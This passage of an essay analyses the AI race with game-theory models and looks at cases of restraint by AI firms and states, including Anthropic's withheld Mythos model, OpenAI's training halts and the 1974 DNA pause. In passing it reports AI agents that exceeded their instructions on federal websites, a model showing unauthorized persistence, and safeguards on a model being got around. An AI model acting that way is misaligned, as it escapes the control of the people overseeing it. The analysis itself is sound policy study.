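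A third game, deadlock, gets less attention. In a deadlock, both sides would rather race together than pause together, so neither is trapped into racing. A company would be in this position if it complained of being forced to race but would turn down a pause that bound all its rivals.

### One number for danger

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, which a philosophy teacher posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2026, has the simplest model. Two players each decide whether to build superintelligence:

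- If nobody builds, both get 0.
- If somebody builds and the AI is safe, the player who finishes first gets W and the other gets L, which is negative.
- If the winner loses control of its AI, both get D, for doom. This happens with probability p.

If both sides build superintelligence, each has an even chance of finishing first. Only the first one matters, because it can stop any later one.

The expected value of building alone is therefore (1 − p)W + pD, and the expected value of staying out while the rival builds is (1 − p)L + pD. If both build, each side's expected value is (1 − p)(W + L)/2 + pD.

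If nobody builds, both players get 0. Building alone has an expected value of (1 − p)W + pD, which falls to 0 at p* = W/(W − D). The game is a prisoner's dilemma when p is below this threshold and a stag hunt when p is above it.

Suppose that W is 10, L is −10 and D is −90, so doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. The threshold is then 10/100, or 10 percent. One player's payoffs on either side of it are:

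| What happens | Chance of doom 5% | Chance of doom 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| You build, rival pauses | 5 | −10 |
| Both build | −4.5 | −18 |
| You pause, rival builds | −14 | −26 |

At 5 percent, building is better whether the rival pauses (5 against 0) or builds (−4.5 against −14). Both players therefore build and end up with −4.5, though both could have had 0 by pausing. At 20 percent, a player whose rival pauses would lose 10 by building, so neither has a reason to break a mutual pause. This makes the mutual pause an equilibrium, an outcome in which neither player gains by changing course alone. But both building is an equilibrium too, since a player whose rival builds gets −18 by building and −26 by pausing.

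The post answers Hunter Ash, who had argued that nuclear deterrence is no model for AI because a country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, whereas building a superintelligence is the same act as using it. Ash concluded that the logic of mutual restraint fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". In this model, 50% is the right threshold only if doom is exactly as bad as winning is good. If doom is 99 times as bad, a 1 percent chance is enough for that logic to hold.

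The threshold formula doesn't contain L. However much a country dreads losing, the dread can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

The threshold depends heavily on the size of W, though. A commenter under the post pointed out that a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing may see winning as the difference between dying and living more or less for ever. If the leader values that as highly as they fear doom, the threshold goes back up to 50 percent.

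### How much trust a pause needs

If the chance of doom is 15 percent, a little above the threshold, the payoff is −5 for building alone, −13.5 when both sides build, and −22 for pausing while the rival builds. A mutual pause is then an equilibrium, so an agreement is possible.

But a player may have to decide without knowing the rival's choice. If q is the probability that the rival pauses, the expected payoff is −22(1 − q) for pausing and −5q − 13.5(1 − q) for building. Pausing is better only when 5q is greater than 8.5(1 − q), that is, when q is above 63 percent. A leader who thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the rival will pause should still build.

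With these payoffs, the trust required is (1 − p)/(9p), where p is the chance of doom. It is 90 percent when the chance of doom is 11 percent, 44 percent when it is 20 percent, and 26 percent when it is 30 percent. Just above the threshold, an agreement is possible in theory, but each side has to be almost certain that the other will comply.

A greater fear of losing raises the trust needed for an agreement. If L is −30 instead of −10, the trust required at a 15 percent chance of doom rises from 63 to 77 percent, though the threshold stays at 10 percent. People who warn about the horrors of coming second are right that this makes agreement harder, but wrong to think that it alone makes agreement impossible.

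Competitive pressure can be real even in a game where rivals could reach an agreement. In a stag hunt, a leader can truthfully say both "we would stop if they did" and "we can't stop yet", because the pressure comes from doubt about the rival. Inspectors might reduce that doubt. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides would still want to cheat even under perfect inspection, unless cheating also brought a penalty.

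### Does a second racer add danger?

The model assumes that the chance of doom is the same whether one side builds or both do. This favours racing, because a player whose rival is already building adds no danger by joining in. Critics of racing mostly reject the assumption, because two rivals in a hurry will presumably test less than one developer without a competitor.

A second racer could change the answer without adding an enormous amount of danger. In the 15 percent case, pausing while the rival builds has a payoff of −22. If both build, each side's expected payoff is −90 times the chance of doom, which is worse than −22 once that chance exceeds about 24 percent. So if a second racer raised the danger from 15 to 25 percent, pausing would be best whatever the rival did. Nobody knows how much danger a second racer adds, but the argument "if they're going to build it anyway, we should too"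 depends on it.

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, made a similar point years earlier in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). In Grace's model, a player should go as slowly as possible even when unaligned AI has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom, the rival is putting everything into speed, and a player who puts everything into safety has no chance of winning. This is because half of the player's safety work also helps the rival, and making the likely winner safer is worth more than a chance of winning with an unsafe system.

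That result holds only if the rival will use the safety research. Grace says that the models probably aren't very good and that the answer changes with many of the numbers. But they show that a low chance of doom and a reckless rival aren't enough to settle whether to race, though most people who talk about races assume they are.

Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, distinguishes what people are doing from what is in their interest. If chess champions play furiously in a hall where all the prizes are for checkers, they are playing chess, but it isn't a chess tournament and their strategy is a mistake. Similarly, AI companies are obviously hurrying, but that doesn't show that hurrying is in their interest.

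Grace then imagines several cities, each racing to pull a large wooden horse through its gates before its enemies bring in theirs. Each horse may hold treasure or enemy soldiers. If a citizen asks why their city is bringing in its horse, "other cities are doing it" is not a good enough answer.

The Trojan horse image makes caution look a little safer than it is. The soldiers in the horse attacked only Troy, but a superintelligence that escaped from a Chinese laboratory would endanger Americans as well, so staying out of the race doesn't keep a country safe if its rival goes ahead. The image does capture the possibility that the prize itself is dangerous, in which case finishing first is no protection. Grace had made the same point in TIME in 2023, comparing AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One of them decides to sprint, reasoning that Bob might do so anyway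 and would be less careful.

### The same game with different numbers

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use the assumptions behind the case for racing to argue against it. People who want America to race assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and want above all to survive. If so, they argue, a rival that saw America getting close would have reason to attack its data centres before it finished. A technology able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat its maker if it got out of control. Even if it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could overpower the rest of their own country, threatening the democracy that the race was meant to defend.

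They conclude that each side would rather nobody built it, and call the situation a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. Mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side, defecting alone 2, mutual defection 1, and holding back alone 0. (Their table prints the two uneven cells in the opposite order, but the text makes the ranking clear.)

Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a government builds anyway. America thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent chance of a fatal loss of control, and that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it, which America considers equally fatal. A government that wants to survive would therefore build. It would change its mind only if it were persuaded that the chance of China building was below 10 percent, which is a demanding standard but well short of certainty. Katzke and Futerman think inspection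 could meet it, because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that are hard to hide.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start from a prisoner's dilemma and change it step by step. At first each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a lone racer gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. They make three changes:

- Mutual racing falls from 2 to 1, because hurrying makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, including nuclear war.
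- Racing alone falls from 4 to 3, because being first may not bring domination. Rivals can steal a model, copy it or sabotage the project.
- Mutual restraint rises from 3 to 5, because countries that cooperate could also share safety research and agree on rules.

The game becomes a stag hunt only with the last change, which adds the benefits of cooperation. After the first two changes, racing ties with restraint if the rival holds back (a payoff of 3 either way) and beats it if the rival races (1 against 0). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that racing is then "no longer the dominant strategy", which is true in the strict sense, but a player would still never do worse by racing. Their case for a stag hunt therefore depends on the benefits of cooperation, and a sceptic may doubt that rivals would ever get them. But they also leave out the possibility that extinction would be far worse than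 domination by a rival, and including it would help their case.

They don't say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. Instead, they argue that no rival is certain to race, and that racing makes a rival more likely to do so. This may well be true, but their tables don't show it, because in them both sides choose once and neither can influence the other.

An earlier example from Grace belongs with these. Building costs 1, a lone builder who survives takes 10 from the other player, and any building at all brings a 50 percent chance that everyone loses 10. All of these games are stag hunts, but the trust they require differs enormously:

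| Source | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Chance of restraint needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 11% |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 33% |
| *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, with a 15% chance of doom | 0 | −5 | −13.5 | −22 | 63% |
| Grace | 0 | −1 | −6 | −10 | 80% |

The last column is calculated from the payoffs in the same way as the 63 percent. Its figures shouldn't be read as estimates, since everyone made up their payoffs to illustrate a ranking, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers to look only at the order. But the order determines only which game it is. How far a government must trust its rival depends on the sizes of the payoffs, which nobody has measured. Katzke and Futerman's claim that inspection "could be far from perfect" is true of their own table but much less true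 of Grace's.

### Models in which somebody always builds

The best-known model of an AI race, and one of the oldest, comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the model, several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has some level of skill and chooses a level of caution, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its skill minus its caution, and the team with the highest score wins. The chance that the AI is safe equals the winner's level of caution.

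A team gets a payoff of 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" if another team succeeds. When enmity is at its maximum of 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose that, in a model of an AI race, teams' skill varies between 0 and 2, their enmity (how much they hate the thought of a rival's success) is 1, and no team knows any team's skill, including its own. With two teams, both choose complete safety and the chance of disaster is zero. With five teams, the chance is 60 percent, because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by cutting corners on safety. Halving the enmity lowers this to 20 percent. If race rhetoric increases enmity, the model gives a precise reason to worry about it.

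The surprising result is about information. With the same two teams and enmity of 1, the chance of disaster rises from zero to 33 percent if each team learns its own skill, and to 42 percent if everyone knows everyone's. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its own precautions to stay ahead. (When enmity is low and skill matters little, full information can be safer than each team knowing only about itself.)

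Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) qualify this in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. Learning about a rival's abilities can also reveal that the two rivals are far apart in ability, in which case they compete less. In their model, the race is usually most dangerous when a small lead makes winning much more likely.

This complicates the case for inspection. Knowing whether a rival is holding back helps in a stag hunt, but knowing how capable the rival is often makes things worse in Armstrong and colleagues' race model. Inspection could avoid this problem if inspectors could confirm that a laboratory had stopped training without revealing how capable its models were.

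In Armstrong and colleagues' model, no team can decide that nobody should build AI. A more recent RAND model, from *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), has the same limit. Two countries choose between a normal and an accelerated programme. The first to reach AGI receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the extra danger. A country on the normal programme has a chance x, below one half, of beating one that accelerates.

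The game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and has a stable cooperative outcome if it is smaller. For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, accelerating against a normal rival is worth 16, so cooperation is possible if the danger, c, is greater than 16. The report's title therefore describes only one of its two results.

Abraham and colleagues call their model "mathematically neutral". The algebra is neutral, but they assume that exactly one country will build AGI, so countries can choose only how fast to develop it. A minister who read the report might conclude that the mathematics had ruled out not building AGI, when the researchers had assumed this from the start. They do list this assumption among the things that later work could change.

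In a repeated version of the game, the countries choose again in every period until AGI arrives, so each can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates. The threat works best when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and careful development brings large benefits until then. It therefore weakens as AGI gets closer, because less time remains to punish a country that cheats. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper, adds dangers that build up over time, which could create conditions for cooperation.

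### Four strategic worlds

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop the assumption that the two sides are equal. Their model has four variables:

- the gap in capability between the frontrunner and the laggard
- the winner's advantage, from 0 (the loser does just as well) to 1 (the winner takes everything)
- the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, measured against a safe win, which is worth 1
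- uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build it, which makes the result depend less on who is ahead

Roussel and colleagues estimate that a state that races and wins runs a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. They base the figure on surveys of AI researchers, in which 38 to 51 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction or permanent loss of control. The median estimate for extinction was nearer 5 percent, so the 15 percent figure is Roussel and colleagues' own judgement of what the surveys imply.

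The variables lead to four "worlds". In Safe Harmony both states pause, whatever the other does. In Trust they are in a stag hunt. In Preemption both race. In Subversion the frontrunner pauses, because it is likely to win anyway and fears a catastrophe, while the laggard races because it sees racing as its only chance to win.

Their formulas give the thresholds for two equal states when the winner takes everything. At the lower of the two levels of uncertainty they plot, both states race if the catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a stag hunt, and above that both pause regardless of what the other does. At the higher level of uncertainty, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because sprinting improves a state's chances less.

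In another scenario in the model, uncertainty is back at the lower level and one state is far enough ahead to have an 88 percent chance of winning if both behave alike. If catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. If America is the frontrunner, this result seems to support Bessent's prediction that the Chinese won't pause, although China hasn't so far behaved much like a laggard racing desperately to catch up.

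In the model, a state that pauses gives up less than the word "pause" suggests. It can still win, and if it does, its superintelligence is completely safe. Pausing in this sense is closer to careful development than to a ban. A government that gave up superintelligence altogether would lose more, so it would need a stronger reason.

Roussel and colleagues think the perceived harm from losing control is rising, which would move the world towards Trust or Harmony. Their evidence includes polls, expert statements, the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and President Biden's executive order that year. But Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so concern among officials can also fall. Two of the paper's authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Their affiliation is a reason to examine the paper's choice of numbers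 closely, though it doesn't affect the algebra.

### Whose payoffs, and whose beliefs?

One leader who doubts the danger can be enough to start a race that the other fears, because each acts on their own estimate of the risk. Suppose, with the payoffs from the LessWrong model, that one leader puts the chance of doom at 20 percent and the other at 5 percent. The second builds whatever the first does. The first would have kept a mutual pause, but since the second is sure to build, the first builds too, for a payoff of −18 instead of −26.

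Officials who think superintelligence is a fantasy, as several of Trump's advisers seem to, put the chance of doom close to zero and may see little reason for a pause. The heads of AI companies often give higher figures. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* cites estimates of 10 percent or more from Amodei and Musk, and concludes that on those estimates an agreement with China should be possible. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, 10 percent is exactly at the threshold, where an agreement requires complete trust.

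More rivals make a pause harder to achieve. Suppose one racer is enough to spoil a pause, and a firm needs to be 63 percent sure that nobody will race before it agrees to stop. If it has four rivals who decide independently, it must be about 89 percent sure that each one will hold back. Real rivals don't decide independently, which could help, since a firm that sees two others stop may be more willing to stop too.

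Firms also have less at stake than states, because a company can lose only what it has and the public can lose far more than that. Suppose that for two firms D is −10 instead of −90, with the same 15 percent chance of doom. A firm's payoff is then 7 if it builds alone, −1.5 if both build, and −10 if it pauses alone. This puts the firms in a prisoner's dilemma, even though the same technology puts their governments in a stag hunt. An executive who cares about people outside the company will have payoffs closer to the public's, but investors may not.

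Some firms may not face a dilemma at all. Coming second in a market can still be very profitable. If L is only −2 and the chance of doom is 3 percent, two firms with the original W and D can each expect about 1.2 from racing together, more than the 0 they would get by pausing. Such firms would be in a deadlock, racing because they wanted to.

These models all fix the payoffs before anyone chooses, but a government can change them. In the firms' prisoner's dilemma, a penalty of more than 7 on any company that built would make it unprofitable to break a mutual pause. A penalty above 8.5 would make pausing the best choice even for a firm whose rival went ahead. The penalty would have to apply to every serious competitor, and one government can impose it on companies under its own laws but not on those abroad.

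## What has happened when a firm or a state held back

Firms and governments have sometimes held back while their rivals carried on, so there is some evidence of what they lose by it. In a game-theory model, by contrast, a player who pauses alone does badly because the modeller chose that payoff.

A common argument against pausing alone, given in a report that Fudan University summarizes, is that a laboratory that stops while its competitors advance will fall behind technically and commercially without achieving its safety aims. This combines two claims, that holding back ruins whoever does it and that it changes nothing. Either can be true without the other. A commuter who leaves her car at home to reduce traffic will be fine, but the road will be about as crowded as before. A whistleblower may lose her job and still get a dangerous factory closed. So how a firm fares after a pause doesn't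 show whether the pause did any good.

### Nine weeks without a public Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model so far, but didn't offer it to the public. The model could find and exploit "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers don't know about, in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the company gave access only to organizations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work. Anthropic added in a footnote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements", meaning that its own safety rules did not require it to withhold the model.

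A public version, Fable 5, came out nine weeks later, on 9 June. It is the same underlying model with safeguards that send risky requests, such as those about hacking or biology, to a weaker model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that it cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models and, according to the company, outscored OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's models on every benchmark. Anthropic had given up nine weeks of general sales, but its model still led on those benchmarks at launch.

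OpenAI took about eleven weeks to catch up with Mythos in hacking ability. On 22 June it updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, which Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) describes as rivalling Mythos. But OpenAI also gave only vetted researchers and partners unrestricted access to such models. This suggests that restraint wasn't pointless, because if it were, one would expect a rival to sell an unguarded equivalent to the public as soon as it could. OpenAI may have had its own reasons, though, since it would also have been blamed if criminals had used its model.

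Anthropic held back less than it appears. Its staff had been using an early version of Mythos since 24 February, so the model could help with the company's research while the public had no access. This internal use did not undermine the limited release, which was meant to let defenders fix their software before attackers had anything similar. An eleven-week head start is useful for that purpose, but it hardly slows the development of AI.

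Some people doubt that Anthropic sacrificed much. *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, from the technology business newsletter Stratechery, sympathizes with cynics who regard the company's warnings as marketing, though it accepts that the cautious rollout may have been justified. It argues that Anthropic sincerely believes in its safety reasons and that those reasons keep turning out to be good for business. For example, Anthropic said at Fable's launch that it would secretly make the model worse at helping people build rival frontier models, so as not to speed up less careful developers. It soon backed down and promised to hand such requests openly to a weaker model. A company sacrifices little when its restraint also holds back competitors. Anthropic gave up more by withholding Mythos, though less than it would have if it had enough computing power to serve everyone.

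On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, apparently after Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said it could comply only by disabling both models for everybody. The government lifted the order and access returned on 1 July. Anthropic could not offer its two best models for nearly three weeks while its rivals kept selling theirs, yet in September Karpf still described it as winning the race.

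Anthropic survived a three-week interruption, which is evidence against the claim that a frontier firm can't survive even a short one. Older Claude models stayed on sale, though, which must have helped, and three weeks is much shorter than a year.

### Stopping the training runs

OpenAI halted training twice within three months, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). The first halt came in July, after the attack on the AI startup Hugging Face. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) adds that the company shifted resources to safety that summer. The second halt came in September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions while searching federal websites.

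Days later OpenAI also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI was worried about unauthorized behaviour. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

So a frontier firm can stop training when it has a strong enough reason. But OpenAI stopped because of a series of accidents that had already put it under pressure from lawmakers, and carrying on had also become expensive. These halts are therefore weaker evidence of what a firm would do for safety alone.

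The pauses were also hard for others to rely on. OpenAI said that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which gave a competitor that might have stopped too neither a date nor anything to check. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

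On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and said no accident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

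StanislavKrym's forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes the announcement, and its readers disagreed about how much the pause meant. One asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another pointed out that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. Outsiders can't settle the question, though evaluators working inside Anthropic perhaps could.

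Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. Lotz also reports that OpenAI first responded to the delay the same day, when Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, according to Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*.

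Neither proposal commits OpenAI to a six-week delay of its own. Both are offers to slow down together. A company in a stag hunt would be expected to make such offers, but one in a prisoner's dilemma might also make them without meaning them.

### How six weeks became two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that Anthropic's delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

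The forecasters have a computer model of how AI progress might accelerate once AI systems do more of the research that produces their successors. They can add a slowdown to the model and see how much later the simulated AI reaches a given level. Because many of the inputs are uncertain, they get a range of possible delays and report the median.

The resulting delay is small mainly because Anthropic delayed a training run without stopping its research. Its staff can keep running experiments and improving their methods, so the run that starts in January should be better than the one that would have started in November. Stopping all progress for six weeks would have delayed everything by 42 days, and a delay of two or three days is about 5 to 7 percent of that. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

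Anthropic also announced an experiment: for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model in research on making future models more capable. This wait is a third as long as the training delay, but it may matter more because it recurs with every new model, and each model that comes into use late slows the work on the next. Lifland estimates that if the practice continued throughout the takeoff, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

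Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Sixty days is the shortest wait that Amodei wants a law to require. They explain that such waits have a limited effect because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

The mathematician Olle Häggström finds the 14-day offer pitiful. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's offer to slowing down to 85 km/h. But Lifland calls the wait "non-negligible", partly because it gives a company practice in slowing down.

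All these figures come from a model of something that hasn't happened, and the forecasters who built it expect very fast progress. If the size of training runs matters more than they assume, a six-week delay would set progress back by more than three days. But the setback is very unlikely to be close to the full six weeks, since most of Anthropic's work continued.

Amodei's "very substantial" and Lifland's two or three days can both be right. Customers buy finished models, so if the next Claude comes out six weeks late, rivals have six more weeks to sell against the old one. But dangerous capabilities depend more on research, so the delay could cost Anthropic a lot of money while barely changing when dangerous AI arrives. Anthropic's stated aim was better security and alignment, and six weeks of work on those could be worthwhile even if the date didn't move, though the delay would be a poor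 way to move it.

### Promises that gave way

Anthropic made these decisions after giving up a promise to pause. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a third version without that promise.

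Anthropic's main reason was competition. In a passage that PC Gamer quotes, the company wrote that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It argued that careful developers would also lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Semafor, a board member wrote that the new system was more flexible than binding the company in advance.

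This is mostly an argument that pausing would make the outcome worse, not that Anthropic couldn't survive a pause. It works only if Anthropic is more careful than whoever would lead in its place, and if a pause would last long enough for Anthropic to lose its influence. The first condition relies on Anthropic's judgment of its own character. As for the second, the events of June suggest that Anthropic can lose a few weeks without losing its position.

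The old promise was also weaker than it sounded, because Brundage found that by 2025 Anthropic's policy already allowed it to relax its safeguards if rivals relaxed theirs. The new policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), does make commitments related to competitors, in an appendix that the company kept in its July revision. TIME reported in February that Anthropic still promised to delay development if its leaders thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

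Asking the leader to wait makes some sense, because it has the most room to do so. But a company that doesn't want to wait can usually convince itself that someone else may be ahead.

Anthropic gave its staff access to an early version of Mythos on the day the new policy took effect. It was worried enough about the model to hold a 24-hour alignment review first, which it had never done before. The old promise probably wouldn't have required a pause, since Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe low. Six weeks later it withheld Mythos from the public, though none of its rules required that either.

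Anthropic still held back after dropping its promise to do so, but others could no longer count on it. In Toner and her co-authors' terms, a company that makes a public promise ties its hands, and rivals can take that into account when they decide what to do. A company that decides case by case may behave just as well, but others can't plan around its decisions in advance.

OpenAI had already made its own safeguards depend on those of its rivals. In April 2025, it revised its Preparedness Framework, the equivalent of Anthropic's policy, to say that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

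OpenAI can use this provision only after a rival has released something dangerous. Fear that a competitor might be about to launch, like the fear that led OpenAI to rush out ChatGPT in November 2022, wouldn't be enough. This limits how far competition can excuse a lower standard. But several companies have such provisions. If one careless developer releases a risky model, a second may lower its safeguards a little in response, and a third may then cite the second as a reason to lower its own. The whole industry could become less safe without any company breaking its written commitments.

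In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, organized a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the statement accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and that the organizers also cited the February decision to drop the pause commitments. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, and by 24 November the organizers counted more than 1,000.

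Anthropic's critics ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they are unlikely to have agreed on what the company should do instead. The charge that Anthropic warns about a race while taking part in it is accurate, and the company has never hidden this. The important question is whether Anthropic makes the race safer by taking part.

Amodei argued in the essay of 30 November that Anthropic lowers the total risk "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist", because other companies copy good practices. He concedes in the same essay that "being ahead also accelerates the field", but doesn't show which effect is larger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, gives a mixed verdict on the company's claim to have put its mission before its revenue. In his view, Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a cost, sometimes doesn't,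 and sometimes has no choice.

### A pause that held: recombinant DNA

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten other American scientists published a letter asking colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments. Researchers had just learned to splice DNA from one organism into another. The group was particularly worried about giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and about putting genes from cancer-causing or other animal viruses into bacteria that might then spread.

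The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 roughly 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could go ahead if laboratories took precautions that matched the danger, but that the riskiest experiments should wait longer. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, issued binding rules for the scientists it funded. Berg later wrote that everyone had observed the pause, even though many scientists had objected to it.

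Holding back did the participants little harm. One of the signatories, Herbert Boyer, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, and within two years it had made human insulin in bacteria. But even fairly mild rules can decide a close race if they burden one competitor more than another, and the later rules did affect who won this one. Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard wanted to use the natural human gene, which required the highest level of containment, so in 1978 it took its experiment to a British military laboratory, where it failed to get the gene. Genentech had built its gene from chemicals, a method the rules hardly restricted.

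Restraint also changed the overall outcome, at least briefly, because everyone who could do the experiments held back. That was much easier than it would be in AI. Few laboratories had the skill, most of them relied on public money, and nobody yet had investors to satisfy. A scientist who cheated also couldn't publish the results without admitting it. Some scientists, including James Watson, who had signed the letter, came to think that it had been a mistake, and the dangers turned out to be smaller than Berg had feared. But nobody could have known that in 1974, and seven months was a short time to wait in order to learn more.

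### A renunciation that the rival ignored

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research on them to defence. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons but has no system of inspections. The United States had destroyed its stockpile by 1973.

The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its programme. From about 1973 it set up a network of supposedly civilian institutes, called Biopreparat, which used new genetic techniques to look for more dangerous germs. The wider programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow didn't admit the truth until 1992.

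People who distrust treaties often cite this case, and it does show that a rival may carry on after a country has stopped. Ken Alibek, who became a senior official in Biopreparat, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* that he and his colleagues hadn't believed Nixon's announcement and assumed the Americans were just hiding their programme better. The United States had stopped, but officials in Moscow gave it little credit because they couldn't check.

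Giving up germ weapons nevertheless did America no harm, partly because it hadn't needed them. Nixon's advisers thought the weapons had little military value, since they were slow and unpredictable, and the country still had thousands of nuclear warheads to deter an attack. The lesson for AI is limited, because people who believe in a race to superintelligence think the winner will be able to overpower everyone else, including countries with nuclear weapons.

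The renunciation didn't restrain the Soviet Union, but other countries mattered too. The biologist Matthew Meselson, who advised the government at the time, had argued that America was foolish to pioneer a cheap weapon of mass destruction that poorer countries could copy. Most countries have since joined the convention, and few besides Iraq are known to have built a substantial arsenal, though many might never have wanted one. But if followers learn from the leader, as Chinese AI companies do when they train on American models, a leader that holds back can slow down countries it isn't thinking about, even while its main rival continues.

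## Does competitive pressure excuse those who compete?

Firms that don't hold back often say that someone else would have gone ahead anyway. Sam Altman used this argument before OpenAI existed. On 25 May 2015 he emailed Elon Musk that he thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" under Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran, with some sort of nonprofit so that the technology would belong to the world. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reprints the exchange from the record of Musk's lawsuit.

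Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. Somebody will build powerful AI whether or not we do.
2. So if we stay out, the world will face the same dangers anyway.
3. An act that leaves the world no worse off isn't wrong.
4. We would handle the technology better than Google would.

*Conclusion:* We may build it, and perhaps we ought to.

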